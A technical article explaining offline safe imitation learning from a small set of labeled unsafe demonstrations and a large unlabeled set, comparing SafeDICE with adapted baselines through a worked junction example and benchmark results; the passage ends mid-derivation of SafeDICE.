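# Offline safe imitation learning from labeled unsafe demonstrations

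## Learning safe behavior from mostly unlabeled data

Offline safe imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that steers a car or a robot, learns to act safely from recordings of past behavior alone, without practicing. The recordings don't include scores for how well or how dangerously anyone acted. In one form of the problem, the only guidance about safety is a small set of recordings labeled unsafe. The remaining recordings are a large, unlabeled mix of safe and unsafe behavior.

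Driving is the usual example, and *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses it. Suppose a company has thousands of recorded human drives that nobody has reviewed, plus a few dozen labeled unsafe because the driver ran a red light or came too close to another vehicle. Some of the unreviewed drives contain the same violations. The learner should learn to drive like the careful drivers in the unreviewed recordings without being told which ones they are.

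Jang, Kim and colleagues first posed the problem in this form in *SafeDICE* (2023) and proposed a first dedicated method. They observed that unsafe examples often accumulate without deliberate collection. For example, crashed cars leave black-box data, and chatbot users report toxic replies. In *UNIQ* (2024), Hoang, Mai and Varakantham add the example of medical records of treatments that ended badly.

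Such marks take less effort to produce than the alternatives. One is a formula that scores the danger of every step. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, argue that writing one can be as hard as designing a reward, because safety requirements are nuanced and depend on context. It is far easier to say that an operation by a surgical robot went wrong than to assign a number to each movement of the instrument. Another alternative is to collect demonstrations vetted as safe, but Seo and colleagues point to a shortage of people who are both safe and good at the task. Vetting also takes longer, because running one red light is enough to mark a drive as unsafe, while confirming that a drive is safe requires watching all of it. However, each mark covers a whole recording, and Hoang and colleagues concede that a recording marked undesirable may contain some good actions.

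The standard way to learn a task without demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. These trials can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that may flail at random early in training, when people may be standing next to it. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) note that exploratory actions on real systems are rarely without consequence, and they list learning from fixed logs among nine obstacles to practical use. Trials also wear down hardware, and resetting the system between them is slow. Banning trials also limits how designers can tune a method's settings. They would naturally deploy several candidate policies and see which one crashes least, but that requires the trials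 the problem forbids. Jang and colleagues raise this objection to two of the four techniques they compare with their own.

### States, policies and costs

A state s describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed and the vehicles around it. An action a is what the agent does in that state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A trajectory, or demonstration, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. D_N is the small set of trajectories labeled unsafe, and D_U is the large unlabeled set.

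Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to turn trajectories into a policy. It treats the task as supervised learning and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely, by minimizing the average of −log π(a|s) over the data. Its errors compound because a small mistake takes the agent to a state the demonstrators rarely visited, where the policy has little training data and errs again.

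Safety enters through a cost c(s,a), a non-negative number for how unsafe a step is. A constrained Markov decision process combines the cost with a reward r(s,a) for doing the task, a rule for how actions lead to new states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps, and a cost limit b. The goal is then to

maximize E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b,

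where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. OpenAI explains the appeal of the limit with a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. With a fixed fine, reckless driving may simply be profitable. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. In offline safe imitation learning the reward, the cost and the limit all exist, but the learner sees none of them. Researchers use them afterwards, to grade the policy.

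Several of the methods work with how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The stationary distribution of a policy is

d_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

With γ = 0.9 the first step counts for 0.1, the second for 0.09, the third for 0.081, and the weights add up to 1. The policy's expected discounted cost is the average of c under d_π, divided by 1 − γ, so two policies with the same stationary distribution are equally safe by this standard. The policy can also be read back from the distribution: π(a|s) is d_π(s,a) divided by the sum of d_π(s,·) over all actions. Not every table of probabilities will do, however. The visits to a state must equal what flows into it, from the starting distribution p_0 and from earlier states:

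Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ) p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} T(s|s',a') d(s',a'),

where T(s|s',a') is the probability that action a' in state s' leads to s. This is the Bellman flow constraint. It keeps a learner from inventing a distribution that visits the destination without ever driving there.

### The mixture model

Jang and colleagues assume that two policies produced the data, a safe one with stationary distribution d_P and an unsafe one with d_N. The labeled set D_N comes from the unsafe policy only, and the unlabeled set from both:

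d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N.

Here α, the unsafe share, is the fraction of the unlabeled data that comes from unsafe behavior. The learner has samples from d_U and d_N. Both α and the target distribution d_P are unknown, and estimating α is a separate problem.

The equation assumes, among other things, that behavior comes in two kinds. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that human drives span a range of costs, with many in the middle, so sorting them into two bins misdescribes the data. The objection is fair for driving, but it is weaker where a violation either happens or does not.

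A second assumption is that the labeled unsafe trajectories come from the same distribution, d_N, as the unsafe trajectories in the unlabeled data. Suppose the labeled drives come from red-light cameras. They will then include many cases of running red lights and hardly any tailgating, while the unlabeled data contains both. A learner that removes from d_U whatever resembles the labeled drives will keep the tailgating and treat it as safe.

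The labels also don't show whether a demonstrator performs the task well. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal et al.) defines both safe and unsafe trajectories as having high return, or total reward. Without such a condition, a learner could remove every violation from the data and still imitate drivers who never reach their destination.

### A road with three choices

A made-up example with a single state shows what the model implies. At a junction, a driver can take a detour, stay on a shared road that careful and careless drivers both use, or cut through a hazard such as a work zone. With one state, the stationary distribution is just the action probabilities. The unsafe share is α = 0.4.

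| | Detour | Shared road | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy, d_P | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Unsafe policy, d_N | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Unlabeled data, d_U | 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.276 |

The last row follows from the other two. For the hazard, 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.036 + 0.24 = 0.276.

Behavioral cloning on the unlabeled data minimizes −Σ_a d_U(a) log π(a), which is smallest when π = d_U. The cloned policy therefore goes through the hazard 27.6 percent of the time, against 6 percent for the safe policy. More data will not help, because the cloned policy already matches d_U exactly. If the limit is going through the hazard in 10 percent of decisions, the safe policy meets it and the cloned policy far exceeds it. Jang and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid world with a safe route and an unsafe route to the goal, where plain cloning follows both.

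Avoiding everything the unsafe drivers did is also a mistake. They take the shared road 40 percent of the time, but many safe drivers take it too. Unsafe drivers account for 87 percent (0.24 out of 0.276) of the unlabeled drives that take the hazard, but only 44 percent (0.16 out of 0.364) of those that take the shared road, which is barely above their 40 percent share of all unlabeled drives. An action is suspect to the extent that it is more common among unsafe drivers than in the unlabeled data as a whole.

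### Why distance from the unsafe data is a poor target

A natural repair is to push the policy away from d_N while holding it near d_U. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q agree and grows as p puts weight where q has little. With a positive weight λ, the learner would

minimize −KL(d_π‖d_N) + λ KL(d_π‖d_U).

Jang and colleagues present this objective but reject it because the KL divergence has no upper bound. The first term can therefore go to minus infinity, which makes the whole objective unbounded below.

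In the junction example, unsafe drivers never take the detour, so any policy that takes it, however rarely, has an infinite divergence from d_N. This includes both the safe policy and a policy that takes the detour 1 percent of the time and the hazard 99 percent. Their divergences from d_U are finite, about 0.19 and 1.23, so both policies score minus infinity and no finite λ separates them.

In practice, a learner estimates d_N, and its estimate for the detour will be small but not zero, so the objective is finite but still unreliable. For a policy that always detours, the divergence from d_N is 4.6 if the estimate for the detour is 0.01 and 9.2 if it is 0.0001, while the divergence from d_U stays at 1.02. An action with a true frequency of 0.01 is absent from 50 independent draws about 60 percent of the time, so a small labeled set is hardly enough to distinguish the two estimates, even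 though the smaller one doubles the main term.

An action that appears in neither dataset, such as driving along the sidewalk, is a worse problem than the detour, which at least happens to be safe. Both divergences are then infinite in principle. When the distributions are estimated, how well the action scores depends on which of two tiny probabilities the learner underestimates more. Minimizing a divergence has an endpoint at zero, where the learner has matched its target, but maximizing the distance from bad behavior has no such endpoint, and many different behaviors are far from bad behavior.

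### Test environments and measures

Most of the evidence in this field comes from three families of simulated tasks. One is the Real-World RL suite by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, which adds practical difficulties, including safety constraints, to an older set of simulated movement tasks. Jang and colleagues use three tasks from the suite. In Cartpole, a sliding cart must swing up a pole while keeping its own position within a limit. In Walker and Quadruped, legged bodies must walk while keeping their joint speeds within limits.

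*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym. A robot moves through a cluttered space to reach goal positions, press the right buttons or push a box, and the layout changes at random in every episode. Depending on the task, the robot must avoid hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the total cost, so a total of 108 means about 108 unsafe steps.

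The third family is DSRL, a collection of ready-made data from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained policies under many cost limits and kept more than 75,000 varied trajectories from 38 tasks, including simulated driving. The trajectories come with rewards and costs, which imitation learning researchers delete before training.

In three studies, the unlabeled data fit the two-part mixture, at least roughly, because the experimenters built them that way. Jang and colleagues train one policy to respect the cost and another to ignore it, then pool trajectories from both. Hoang and colleagues combine 1,600 unsafe trajectories with 100, 400 or 1,600 safe ones, so the unsafe share α ranges from 0.94 to 0.5. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal and colleagues draw on DSRL but call a trajectory safe only if its cost is in the bottom quarter and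 unsafe only if it is in the top quarter, which removes the middle half. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how a method would handle the in-between drives of a real fleet.

Evaluations often use four measures. Normalized return puts task performance on a common scale, mainly to detect policies that stay safe by doing nothing useful. Mean cost is the average total cost per test run. The violation ratio is the share of runs that exceed the cost limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) cost is the mean cost of the worst runs, usually the worst 10 or 20 percent. If nine runs have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 100, the mean cost is 10 and the CVaR 10% cost is 100.

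Plain cloning is a baseline for all of these. The figures below, from Jang and colleagues, compare the cloned policy with the two kinds of demonstration in its training data.

| Task | Mean cost of safe demonstrations | Mean cost of unsafe demonstrations | Cloning: mean cost | Cloning: violation ratio | Cloning: CVaR 10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72 | 317 | 184 | 0.48 | 393 |
| Walker | 56 | 378 | 152 | 0.22 | 531 |
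| Quadruped | 97 | 324 | 178 | 0.38 | 328 |
| Goal | 14 | 108 | 51 | 0.38 | 110 |
| Button | 12 | 166 | 98 | 0.49 | 221 |

In every task the clone's mean cost falls between those of the two groups it copied, as the junction example suggests. The tail needs a separate measure because, in Walker, the clone has the lowest violation ratio of the five tasks, yet its worst runs have a far higher cost than the average unsafe demonstration.

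Return also needs careful interpretation. In Button, the safe demonstrations have a mean return of 8.3 and the unsafe ones 21.9, so a policy that learns to be safe will probably have a lower return.

Normalized costs are not directly comparable across papers. Liu and colleagues divide the cost by the limit, so 1 means the cost equals the limit. *SafeMIL* subtracts the cost of a constrained-RL reference, a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so 0 means as safe as the reference. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues keep that zero point but set 1 at the maximum episode cost. A constrained-RL reference is also not always the safest policy. When Jang and colleagues trained one on the Button data with all the true annotations, its mean cost was 111, higher than that of plain cloning.

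## Adapting earlier methods: discriminator weights, rankings and negative likelihood

Besides plain cloning, Jang and colleagues compared their method with three techniques they adapted from related problems. One weights each recorded action by the output of a classifier. Another learns a score that ranks unlabeled trajectories above unsafe ones. The third makes unlabeled actions more likely under the policy and labeled unsafe actions less likely.

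With unlimited data, all three depend on the same quantity: how common an action is in the unlabeled data relative to the unsafe data. Under the mixture model this ratio is

d_U/d_N = α + (1 − α) d_P/d_N,

so it is never below the unsafe share α, and it is higher for actions that safe drivers favor. At the junction it is infinite for the detour, 0.91 for the shared road (0.364/0.40) and 0.46 for the hazard (0.276/0.60). The methods differ in how they turn the ratio into a policy and in what goes wrong when the data give a poor estimate of it.

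### Weighting actions with a discriminator

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, built discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC) for nearly the opposite situation, in which the learner has a few expert demonstrations and a large set of recordings of uneven quality. Because the expert demonstrations are too few to clone alone and cloning everything would copy the bad recordings, DWBC trains a discriminator to find expert-like actions in the large set and clones those more heavily. It scored best of six methods on 27 of 36 simulated robot tasks. In a task with a hopping robot, they mixed 90 percent of the expert data into 1,000 random trajectories. DWBC scored 87 on a scale where the expert scores 100, compared with 24 for cloning the remaining expert data and 2 for cloning the large set.

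The discriminator h(s,a) outputs a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary classifier would learn to output 1 for expert samples and 0 for everything in the large set, including the good actions there, merely because nobody labeled them. Xu and colleagues correct for this with positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from labeled positive examples and unlabeled ones. Writing E_E for the average over the expert data and E_U for the average over the unlabeled data, the discriminator should

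minimize η E_E[−log h] + E_U[−log(1 − h)] − η E_E[−log(1 − h)],

where η is a setting that stands for the share of expert samples in the unlabeled data. The middle term penalizes a high output on every unlabeled sample, hidden expert samples included. The last term subtracts an estimate of the penalty on those hidden samples, with the labeled expert data as a stand-in. If η is right, what remains is the penalty on the non-expert samples alone.

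The discriminator also takes the policy's log-probability, log π(a|s), as an input. Xu and colleagues justify this with a case where the expert data cover only the ends of trajectories and the unlabeled data cover mostly the beginnings. Every unlabeled state then looks unlike the expert data, so the discriminator has little useful information. The log-probability adds some if the policy already assigns high probability to expert actions. For a fixed policy, though, log π(a|s) is a function of s and a, so the extra input cannot change the ideal discriminator. It can only help a real network approximate that ideal, or hinder it early in training, when the policy is still poor.

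Jang and colleagues reverse the labels. The unsafe demonstrations take the place of the expert ones, so a high output now means unsafe, and the discriminator should

minimize η E_N[−log h] + E_U[−log(1 − h)] − η E_N[−log(1 − h)].

This is negative-unlabeled learning. The policy then clones the unlabeled data, weighting each action by 1 − h(s,a). In the original method, Xu and colleagues weight each unlabeled sample by 1/(1 − h) and clip h to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights therefore run from about 1.1 to 10, so even the least expert-like action keeps a ninth of the maximum weight. They also clone the expert data, with a separate weight. In the reversed version, the weight can fall to zero, and the policy never clones the labeled set because it contains the behavior to avoid.

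The ideal discriminator follows from collecting the terms for a single state-action pair:

−η d_N log h − (d_U − η d_N) log(1 − h).

As long as d_U is larger than η d_N, both coefficients d_U − η d_N and η d_N are non-negative, and setting the derivative to zero gives

h* = η d_N/d_U.

Weighted cloning on the unlabeled data then counts each pair in proportion to d_U(1 − h*) = d_U − η d_N. If η equals the true unsafe share α, the ideal discriminator outputs the unsafe drivers' share of each action. In that case d_U − η d_N equals (1 − α) d_P, the safe part of the mixture, so the cloned policy equals the safe policy.

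The policy at the junction depends heavily on η:

| η | Detour | Shared road | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning) | 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.276 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.355 | 0.195 |
| 0.4 (the true unsafe share) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.46 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

With η = 0.2, the learner subtracts only half of the unsafe drivers' contribution, and the policy still goes through the hazard 19.5 percent of the time, nearly twice the 10 percent limit. When η is above 0.46, the loss has no minimum. For example, at η = 0.5, the coefficient d_U − η d_N for the hazard is 0.276 − 0.30 = −0.024, so its term in the loss becomes 0.024 log(1 − h), which falls without limit as h approaches 1.

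This would do little harm to a learner that stores a separate output for each action. The hazard's weight would go to zero, and the policy would choose the detour 69 percent of the time and the shared road 31 percent. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so training that keeps pushing its output toward 1 for some inputs can distort its output for others.

The true α never exceeds the smallest value of d_U/d_N, so setting η = α is safe in theory, but not with finite data. Steering angles and joint positions are continuous, so a labeled unsafe action will almost never have an exact duplicate in the unlabeled data. Its measured frequency there is then zero, so its coefficient is −η d_N, and a sufficiently flexible discriminator can drive the loss to minus infinity for any positive η. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues,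 2017) describes this failure in ordinary classification, where a very flexible model's estimated loss on the training data goes negative and the classifier overfits. The paper replaces the estimate with one that cannot go negative.

Jang and colleagues keep the uncorrected loss but add a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply the output can change between nearby inputs and so discourages spikes at individual samples. Burnwal and colleagues list no such penalty for their version of the baseline and fix η at 0.5 on every task, which may affect comparisons with the earlier results.

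The small labeled set causes another difficulty. Jang and colleagues have 10 labeled trajectories and 2,000 unlabeled ones in Walker. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) argues that such an imbalance tends to bias a discriminator's decision boundary and make the cloning weights unreliable. The DWBC loss averages over each set separately, so unequal sizes do not affect its ideal solution. But ten trajectories give only a rough estimate of d_N, which leads to errors in the weights.

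Reversing the labels also reverses the effect of those gaps. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that expert-based weights waste good data, because recordings outside the expert's distribution get small weights even when they are good. With unsafe labels, anything outside the labeled distribution, such as tailgating in the red-light camera example, gets a weight near 1, however bad it is. This error is worse for safety, because the original method at least discards unfamiliar data.

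Jang and colleagues tried eight values of η from 0.01 to 0.8 and reported the best. Compared with plain cloning, this reduced the mean cost from 152 to 106 in Walker but only from 178 to 167 in Quadruped, and the cost rose slightly in Cartpole, from 184 to 190. When they varied η in Walker, the results changed widely, and in some runs the policy stopped performing the task properly. Choosing the best η required test runs, so even these modest gains are optimistic estimates.

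Xu and colleagues found a partial substitute for test runs in the original method. Because the discriminator takes log π as an input, it can compare finished policies without running them. They give it the expert's state-action pairs with each candidate policy's log-probabilities, then average its output. In three tasks with nine policies each, the averages put almost every pair of policies in the right order. This would be hard to use for choosing η in the reversed version, because there are no expert pairs to feed in and the discriminator itself depends on η. Estimating the unsafe share from the data is more direct.

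### Ranking unlabeled trajectories above unsafe ones

The ranking baseline descends from T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), a method for training agents to outperform their demonstrators. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) starts with mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to assign a reward to each state so that better-ranked trajectories have higher totals, then trains an agent by trial and error to maximize that reward. A reward that captures why one poor attempt is better than another may also favor behavior better than any of the demonstrations. In seven of eight Atari games, the resulting agent scored higher than the best demonstration.

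The network learns from a Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. If R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory τ, the model sets the probability that τ_i ranks above τ_j to

exp R(τ_i) / (exp R(τ_i) + exp R(τ_j)),

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the ranked pairs. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

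The trajectories in offline safe imitation learning come without rankings, so Jang and colleagues rank every unlabeled trajectory above every labeled unsafe one. They learn a reward R(s,a) that depends on the action as well as the state. Since the agent cannot run trials, they replace the trial-and-error stage with behavior cloning on the unlabeled data, weighting each action by R(s,a).

Jang and colleagues themselves object that this baseline's learned reward may favor unsafe behavior, because some of the unlabeled trajectories are unsafe and the loss ranks those above the labeled ones too. With α = 0.4, 40 percent of the declared preferences rank one unsafe trajectory above another. These pairs are uninformative, and any harm they cause depends on how they affect the ideal score.

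Consider single actions first. Take two actions x and y, and suppose that one came from the unlabeled data and the other from the unsafe data. The probability that x is the unlabeled one is

d_U(x) d_N(y) / (d_U(x) d_N(y) + d_U(y) d_N(x)).

The Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly this probability, for every pair at once, if the score is

R(x) = log(d_U(x)/d_N(x)) + constant.

This is therefore the ideal score when nothing restricts its form. Since d_U/d_N equals α + (1 − α) d_P/d_N, it rises whenever d_P/d_N rises, so the hidden unsafe samples cannot change which of two actions scores higher.

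False pairs between two unsafe drivers do reduce the difference in scores. At the junction, the shared road scores log 0.91 = −0.09 and the hazard log 0.46 = −0.78, a gap of 0.68. If the unlabeled data were all safe, the scores would be log 0.85 and log 0.10, a gap of 2.14. The false pairs cancel out, because the shared road is on the unlabeled side as often as the hazard is, but they dilute the signal from the remaining 60 percent. The dilution becomes severe as α grows. At α = 0.94, the highest share in the UNIQ experiments, the gap is only 0.05, and a learner with a small labeled set could easily get the order wrong.

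So the objection fails for an ideal learner. Jang and colleagues' grid world experiment supports this, since the ranking method avoided the unsafe route completely when it had enough data for a simple map. But the objection is serious when data are limited. A flexible network can lower the loss by recognizing the individual trajectories in the labeled set, perhaps from an unusual starting position, and scoring everything else higher. A hidden unsafe trajectory then gets a high score because it is not among the few that the network has memorized. This problem should get worse as the labeled set shrinks. When Jang and colleagues varied the number of labeled trajectories in Walker between 50 and 5, the ranking method came close to SafeDICE with many labels, but its results depended heavily on the number of labels.

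Brown and colleagues provide some evidence of how much noise the loss can tolerate. In one robot task, their method worked well until about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. When they asked crowd workers to compare Atari recordings, between 63 and 88 percent of the pairs were correct, and the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. In the safety problem, about half of the unsafe-unsafe pairs will contradict the true costs if those costs vary. These contradictory pairs make up 20 percent of all pairs at α = 0.4 and 47 percent at α = 0.94. The comparison is rough because the errors in the robot task came from swapping neighbors in a ranking, but 47 percent is far outside the range they tested.

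Adding up rewards over a trajectory brings a further complication. For whole trajectories, the ideal score is the log of how much more probable τ is in the unlabeled data than in the unsafe data. The probabilities of moving between states are the same for both policies and cancel, which leaves

log(α + (1 − α) Π_t π_P(a_t|s_t)/π_N(a_t|s_t)),

where Π_t multiplies over the steps. If α were zero, the logarithm would turn the product into a sum, and a sum of step rewards could match it exactly. With hidden unsafe trajectories it cannot. Suppose each driver passes the junction twice. Two trips on the shared road have an ideal score of −0.18, one shared trip and one through the hazard −0.80, and two through the hazard −0.90. The first hazard lowers the score by 0.61 and the second by only 0.11, but a sum has to deduct the same amount each time. The learned rewards are then a compromise over all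 pairs, and the guarantee about the order no longer holds.

Labels for whole trajectories also penalize harmless steps. Brown and colleagues train on pairs of short segments, 50 steps long in the robot tasks, to get more examples from few demonstrations, and each segment inherits the rank of its trajectory. Burnwal and colleagues use five-step segments in their version of the baseline, and many such segments of an unsafe drive contain no violation.

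The least noticed weakness is in the cloning step. For segments of equal length, adding the same constant to every reward changes the cloning weights but not the ranking loss. Suppose the learner estimates the unsafe frequency of the detour as 0.01, so the detour scores log(0.36/0.01) = 3.58. If the constant is 1, the weights are 4.58 for the detour, 0.91 for the shared road and 0.22 for the hazard, and the cloned policy goes through the hazard 3 percent of the time. If the constant is 5, the weights are 8.58, 4.91 and 4.22, and the policy goes through the hazard 19 percent of the time. With no constant, the shared road and the hazard have negative weights, so cloning pushes their probabilities toward zero without limit. The final probabilities then depend on something outside the loss and unrelated to safety, such as the output range of the network.

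The ranking method's results are therefore uneven. In Walker, it reduced the mean cost from plain cloning's 152 to 128. In Cartpole, it raised the cost from 184 to 230, and normalized return fell from 100 to 84. In later reruns by Burnwal and colleagues, however, it had the lowest cost of all the imitation methods on one navigation task.

### Subtracting the unsafe likelihood

The last baseline comes from text generation. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steer a finished model away from toxic text by consulting two smaller models at every step: an "expert" trained on acceptable comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. If P is the original model's distribution and P⁺ and P⁻ are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the combined distribution is proportional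 to

P × (P⁺/P⁻)^κ,

where κ sets the strength of the steering. Tokens that are more common in toxic text than in acceptable text become less likely.

An offline safe imitation learner has only the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues tested that case by using the original model as the expert, which makes the distribution proportional to P^(1+κ)/(P⁻)^κ. They generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt with GPT-2, a language model, and measured how often at least one was toxic. The rate was 52 percent without steering, 19 percent with the anti-expert alone, and 13 percent with the largest expert and anti-expert together. The anti-expert alone made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another model, rose from 25 to 52 with the anti-expert alone and to 32 with both. So unsafe examples alone provide much of the benefit, but examples of the desired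 behavior help keep the output normal.

Before applying the correction, Liu and colleagues discard every token outside the original model's likely choices. Without this step, the correction could greatly raise the probability of a token that is very rare in ordinary text but rarer still in toxic text. In driving, it could do the same for steering onto the sidewalk if that action is very rare in ordinary demonstrations and rarer still in unsafe ones.

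Jang and colleagues make two versions for policies. In the grid world, they clone one policy from the unlabeled data and another from the unsafe data, then use π_U(a|s) − κ π_N(a|s) as the new policy. At the junction, κ = 0.4 gives the safe policy once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With more than one state, no single κ is generally right, because the correct multiple in state s is α d_N(s)/d_U(s), where d_N(s) and d_U(s) are the frequencies of state s in the unsafe and unlabeled data. This multiple is large on roads that mainly unsafe drivers use and small elsewhere.

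For continuous actions, they move the subtraction into training. The policy should

minimize −E_U[log π(a|s)] + κ E_N[log π(a|s)].

The first term is plain cloning, and the second penalizes likelihood on the labeled unsafe actions. For each state-action pair, the two terms sum to −(d_U − κ d_N) log π, where the coefficient has the same form as in DWBC. If d_U exceeds κ d_N everywhere, the best policy has π(a|s) proportional to d_U(s,a) − κ d_N(s,a). Setting κ = α recovers the safe policy in every state, because the calculation now includes state frequencies. The rows of the DWBC table therefore apply here too, with κ in place of η.

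The loss is unbounded below once κ exceeds the smallest value of d_U/d_N. At κ = 0.5, for example, the hazard contributes 0.024 log π(hazard), which goes to minus infinity as the probability of the hazard goes to zero. With finite continuous data and a flexible enough policy, the loss is unbounded for any positive κ if an unsafe action has no duplicate in the unlabeled set, just as it is for the discriminator.

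Apart from a constant, this loss equals KL(d_U‖d_π) − κ KL(d_N‖d_π) at the junction. It is the objective that Jang and colleagues reject for their own method, but with the two distributions in each divergence swapped. The swap is an improvement because taking the detour no longer earns an infinite bonus, and the loss has a proper minimum for small κ. A policy can still earn an infinite bonus by giving zero probability to something unsafe drivers do, and whether the first term outweighs that bonus depends on κ.

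The difference from DWBC is where the damage occurs. DWBC's cloning weights stay between 0 and 1 even when the discriminator overshoots, so its policy always imitates some selection of recorded actions. Subtracting a likelihood can push a policy away from all of them. Suppose careful drivers steer to +1 on average and careless drivers to −1, with α = 0.4, so the unlabeled average is 0.2. A common policy for continuous actions outputs a bell curve, and if its width is fixed, the loss is lowest when the center is at

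(0.2 + κ)/(1 − κ).

With κ = 0.4 the center is at 1, which is correct. With κ = 0.6 it is at 2, and with κ = 0.8 it is at 5, a steering angle that no driver ever used. At κ = 1 the loss has no minimum. If the policy also learns the width of its curve, the loss can fall to minus infinity at κ = 0.6, provided each group steers fairly consistently. This happens because narrowing the curve around 2 lowers the likelihood of the unsafe actions faster than that of the unlabeled ones.

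This kind of extrapolation may explain what Jang and colleagues saw. In the grid world, some settings produced movements unlike anything in the demonstrations. In Walker, performance varied sharply with κ, and the method failed easily when there were few labeled trajectories. They again tried eight values of κ from 0.01 to 0.8 and reported the best, but the mean cost was within about two points of plain cloning's in four of the five tasks and higher in Walker (173 against 152). Values of κ large enough to remove much of the unsafe behavior apparently also ruined the policy, so the usable values would be so small that the method was little more than cloning.

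## SafeDICE, 2023: matching the safe part of the data

All the adapted baselines work by adjusting a cloning loss. SafeDICE, the method that Jang and colleagues designed for this problem, starts from the mixture equation d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N. Solving it for the safe policy's stationary distribution gives

d_P = (d_U − α d_N)/(1 − α).

If α is known, a learner can subtract the unsafe drivers' contribution from the unlabeled data and look for a policy whose visits match what remains. Jang and colleagues derive the method for a known α and estimate α afterwards.

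With α known, the learner should

minimize KL(d_π‖(d_U − α d_N)/(1 − α)).

Unlike the objective that rewards distance from the unsafe data, this one has a finite minimum. At the junction, the safe policy scores 0, and a policy that takes the detour 1 percent of the time and the hazard 99 percent scores 2.73. Both scored minus infinity under the rejected objective. The order of the two distributions also suits a safety problem, because it penalizes a policy much more for doing what safe drivers avoid than for dropping some of their options. Always driving through the hazard, which safe drivers rarely do, scores log(1/0.06) = 2.81, while always taking the detour scores only log(1/0.60) = 0.51.

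### What the flow constraint adds

With perfect estimates, the subtraction would be enough, and DWBC with η = α would do equally well. SafeDICE differs when the estimates are imperfect, because it also requires its solution to satisfy the Bellman flow constraint, which requires the visits to each state to equal the flow into it.

Suppose a road forks and each branch continues for the rest of the drive. Half of the drivers in the unlabeled data turn left. Of all the drivers in that data, 40 percent are unsafe, and 87.5 percent of the unsafe drivers turn left, so (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.875)/0.6 = 25 percent of the safe drivers turn left. With γ = 0.9, the fork accounts for 10 percent of the discounted visits and the two branches for the rest.

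Ten labeled drives contain only ten decisions at the fork but thousands of steps on the branches. A discriminator could easily learn to associate the left branch with unsafe driving and miss the difference at the fork. In that case, the subtraction gives the middle column below.

| | Unlabeled data | Estimated target | Closest valid distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork, turn left | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.027 |
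| At the fork, turn right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| On the left branch | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.244 |
| On the right branch | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.656 |

No policy could produce the estimated target, because half of the cars in it turn left at the fork but only a quarter of the later traffic is on the left branch. Cloning with weights taken directly from the target would still turn left half of the time, because the target contains no evidence against turning left at the fork itself. In a valid distribution, the share of cars that turn left must match the share later on the left branch, so evidence from the branches also affects the decision at the fork. The valid distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the target turns left 27 percent of the time, close to the correct 25 percent.

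The constraint also carries the discriminator's mistakes back to earlier decisions. If the discriminator wrongly rated the left branch as likely unsafe, the constraint would steer cars away from a safe road. It therefore helps overall only if the discriminator is more reliable about later steps than about the decisions that lead to them.

### From a constraint to a single minimization

To enforce the constraint, Jang and colleagues give every state s a Lagrange multiplier ν(s), which acts as a price on any imbalance between the visits to that state and the flow into it. The problem becomes

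max over d, min over ν of −KL(d‖d_P) + Σ_s ν(s) [(1 − γ) p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} T(s|s',a') d(s',a') − Σ_a d(s,a)].

If the visits to some state do not balance, the bracket for that state is not zero, and minimizing over ν can push the whole expression to minus infinity. This cannot happen only when the distribution is a valid stationary distribution.

The expression still contains averages over d, the visits of a policy that nobody has run. SafeDICE gets around this with the correction ratio

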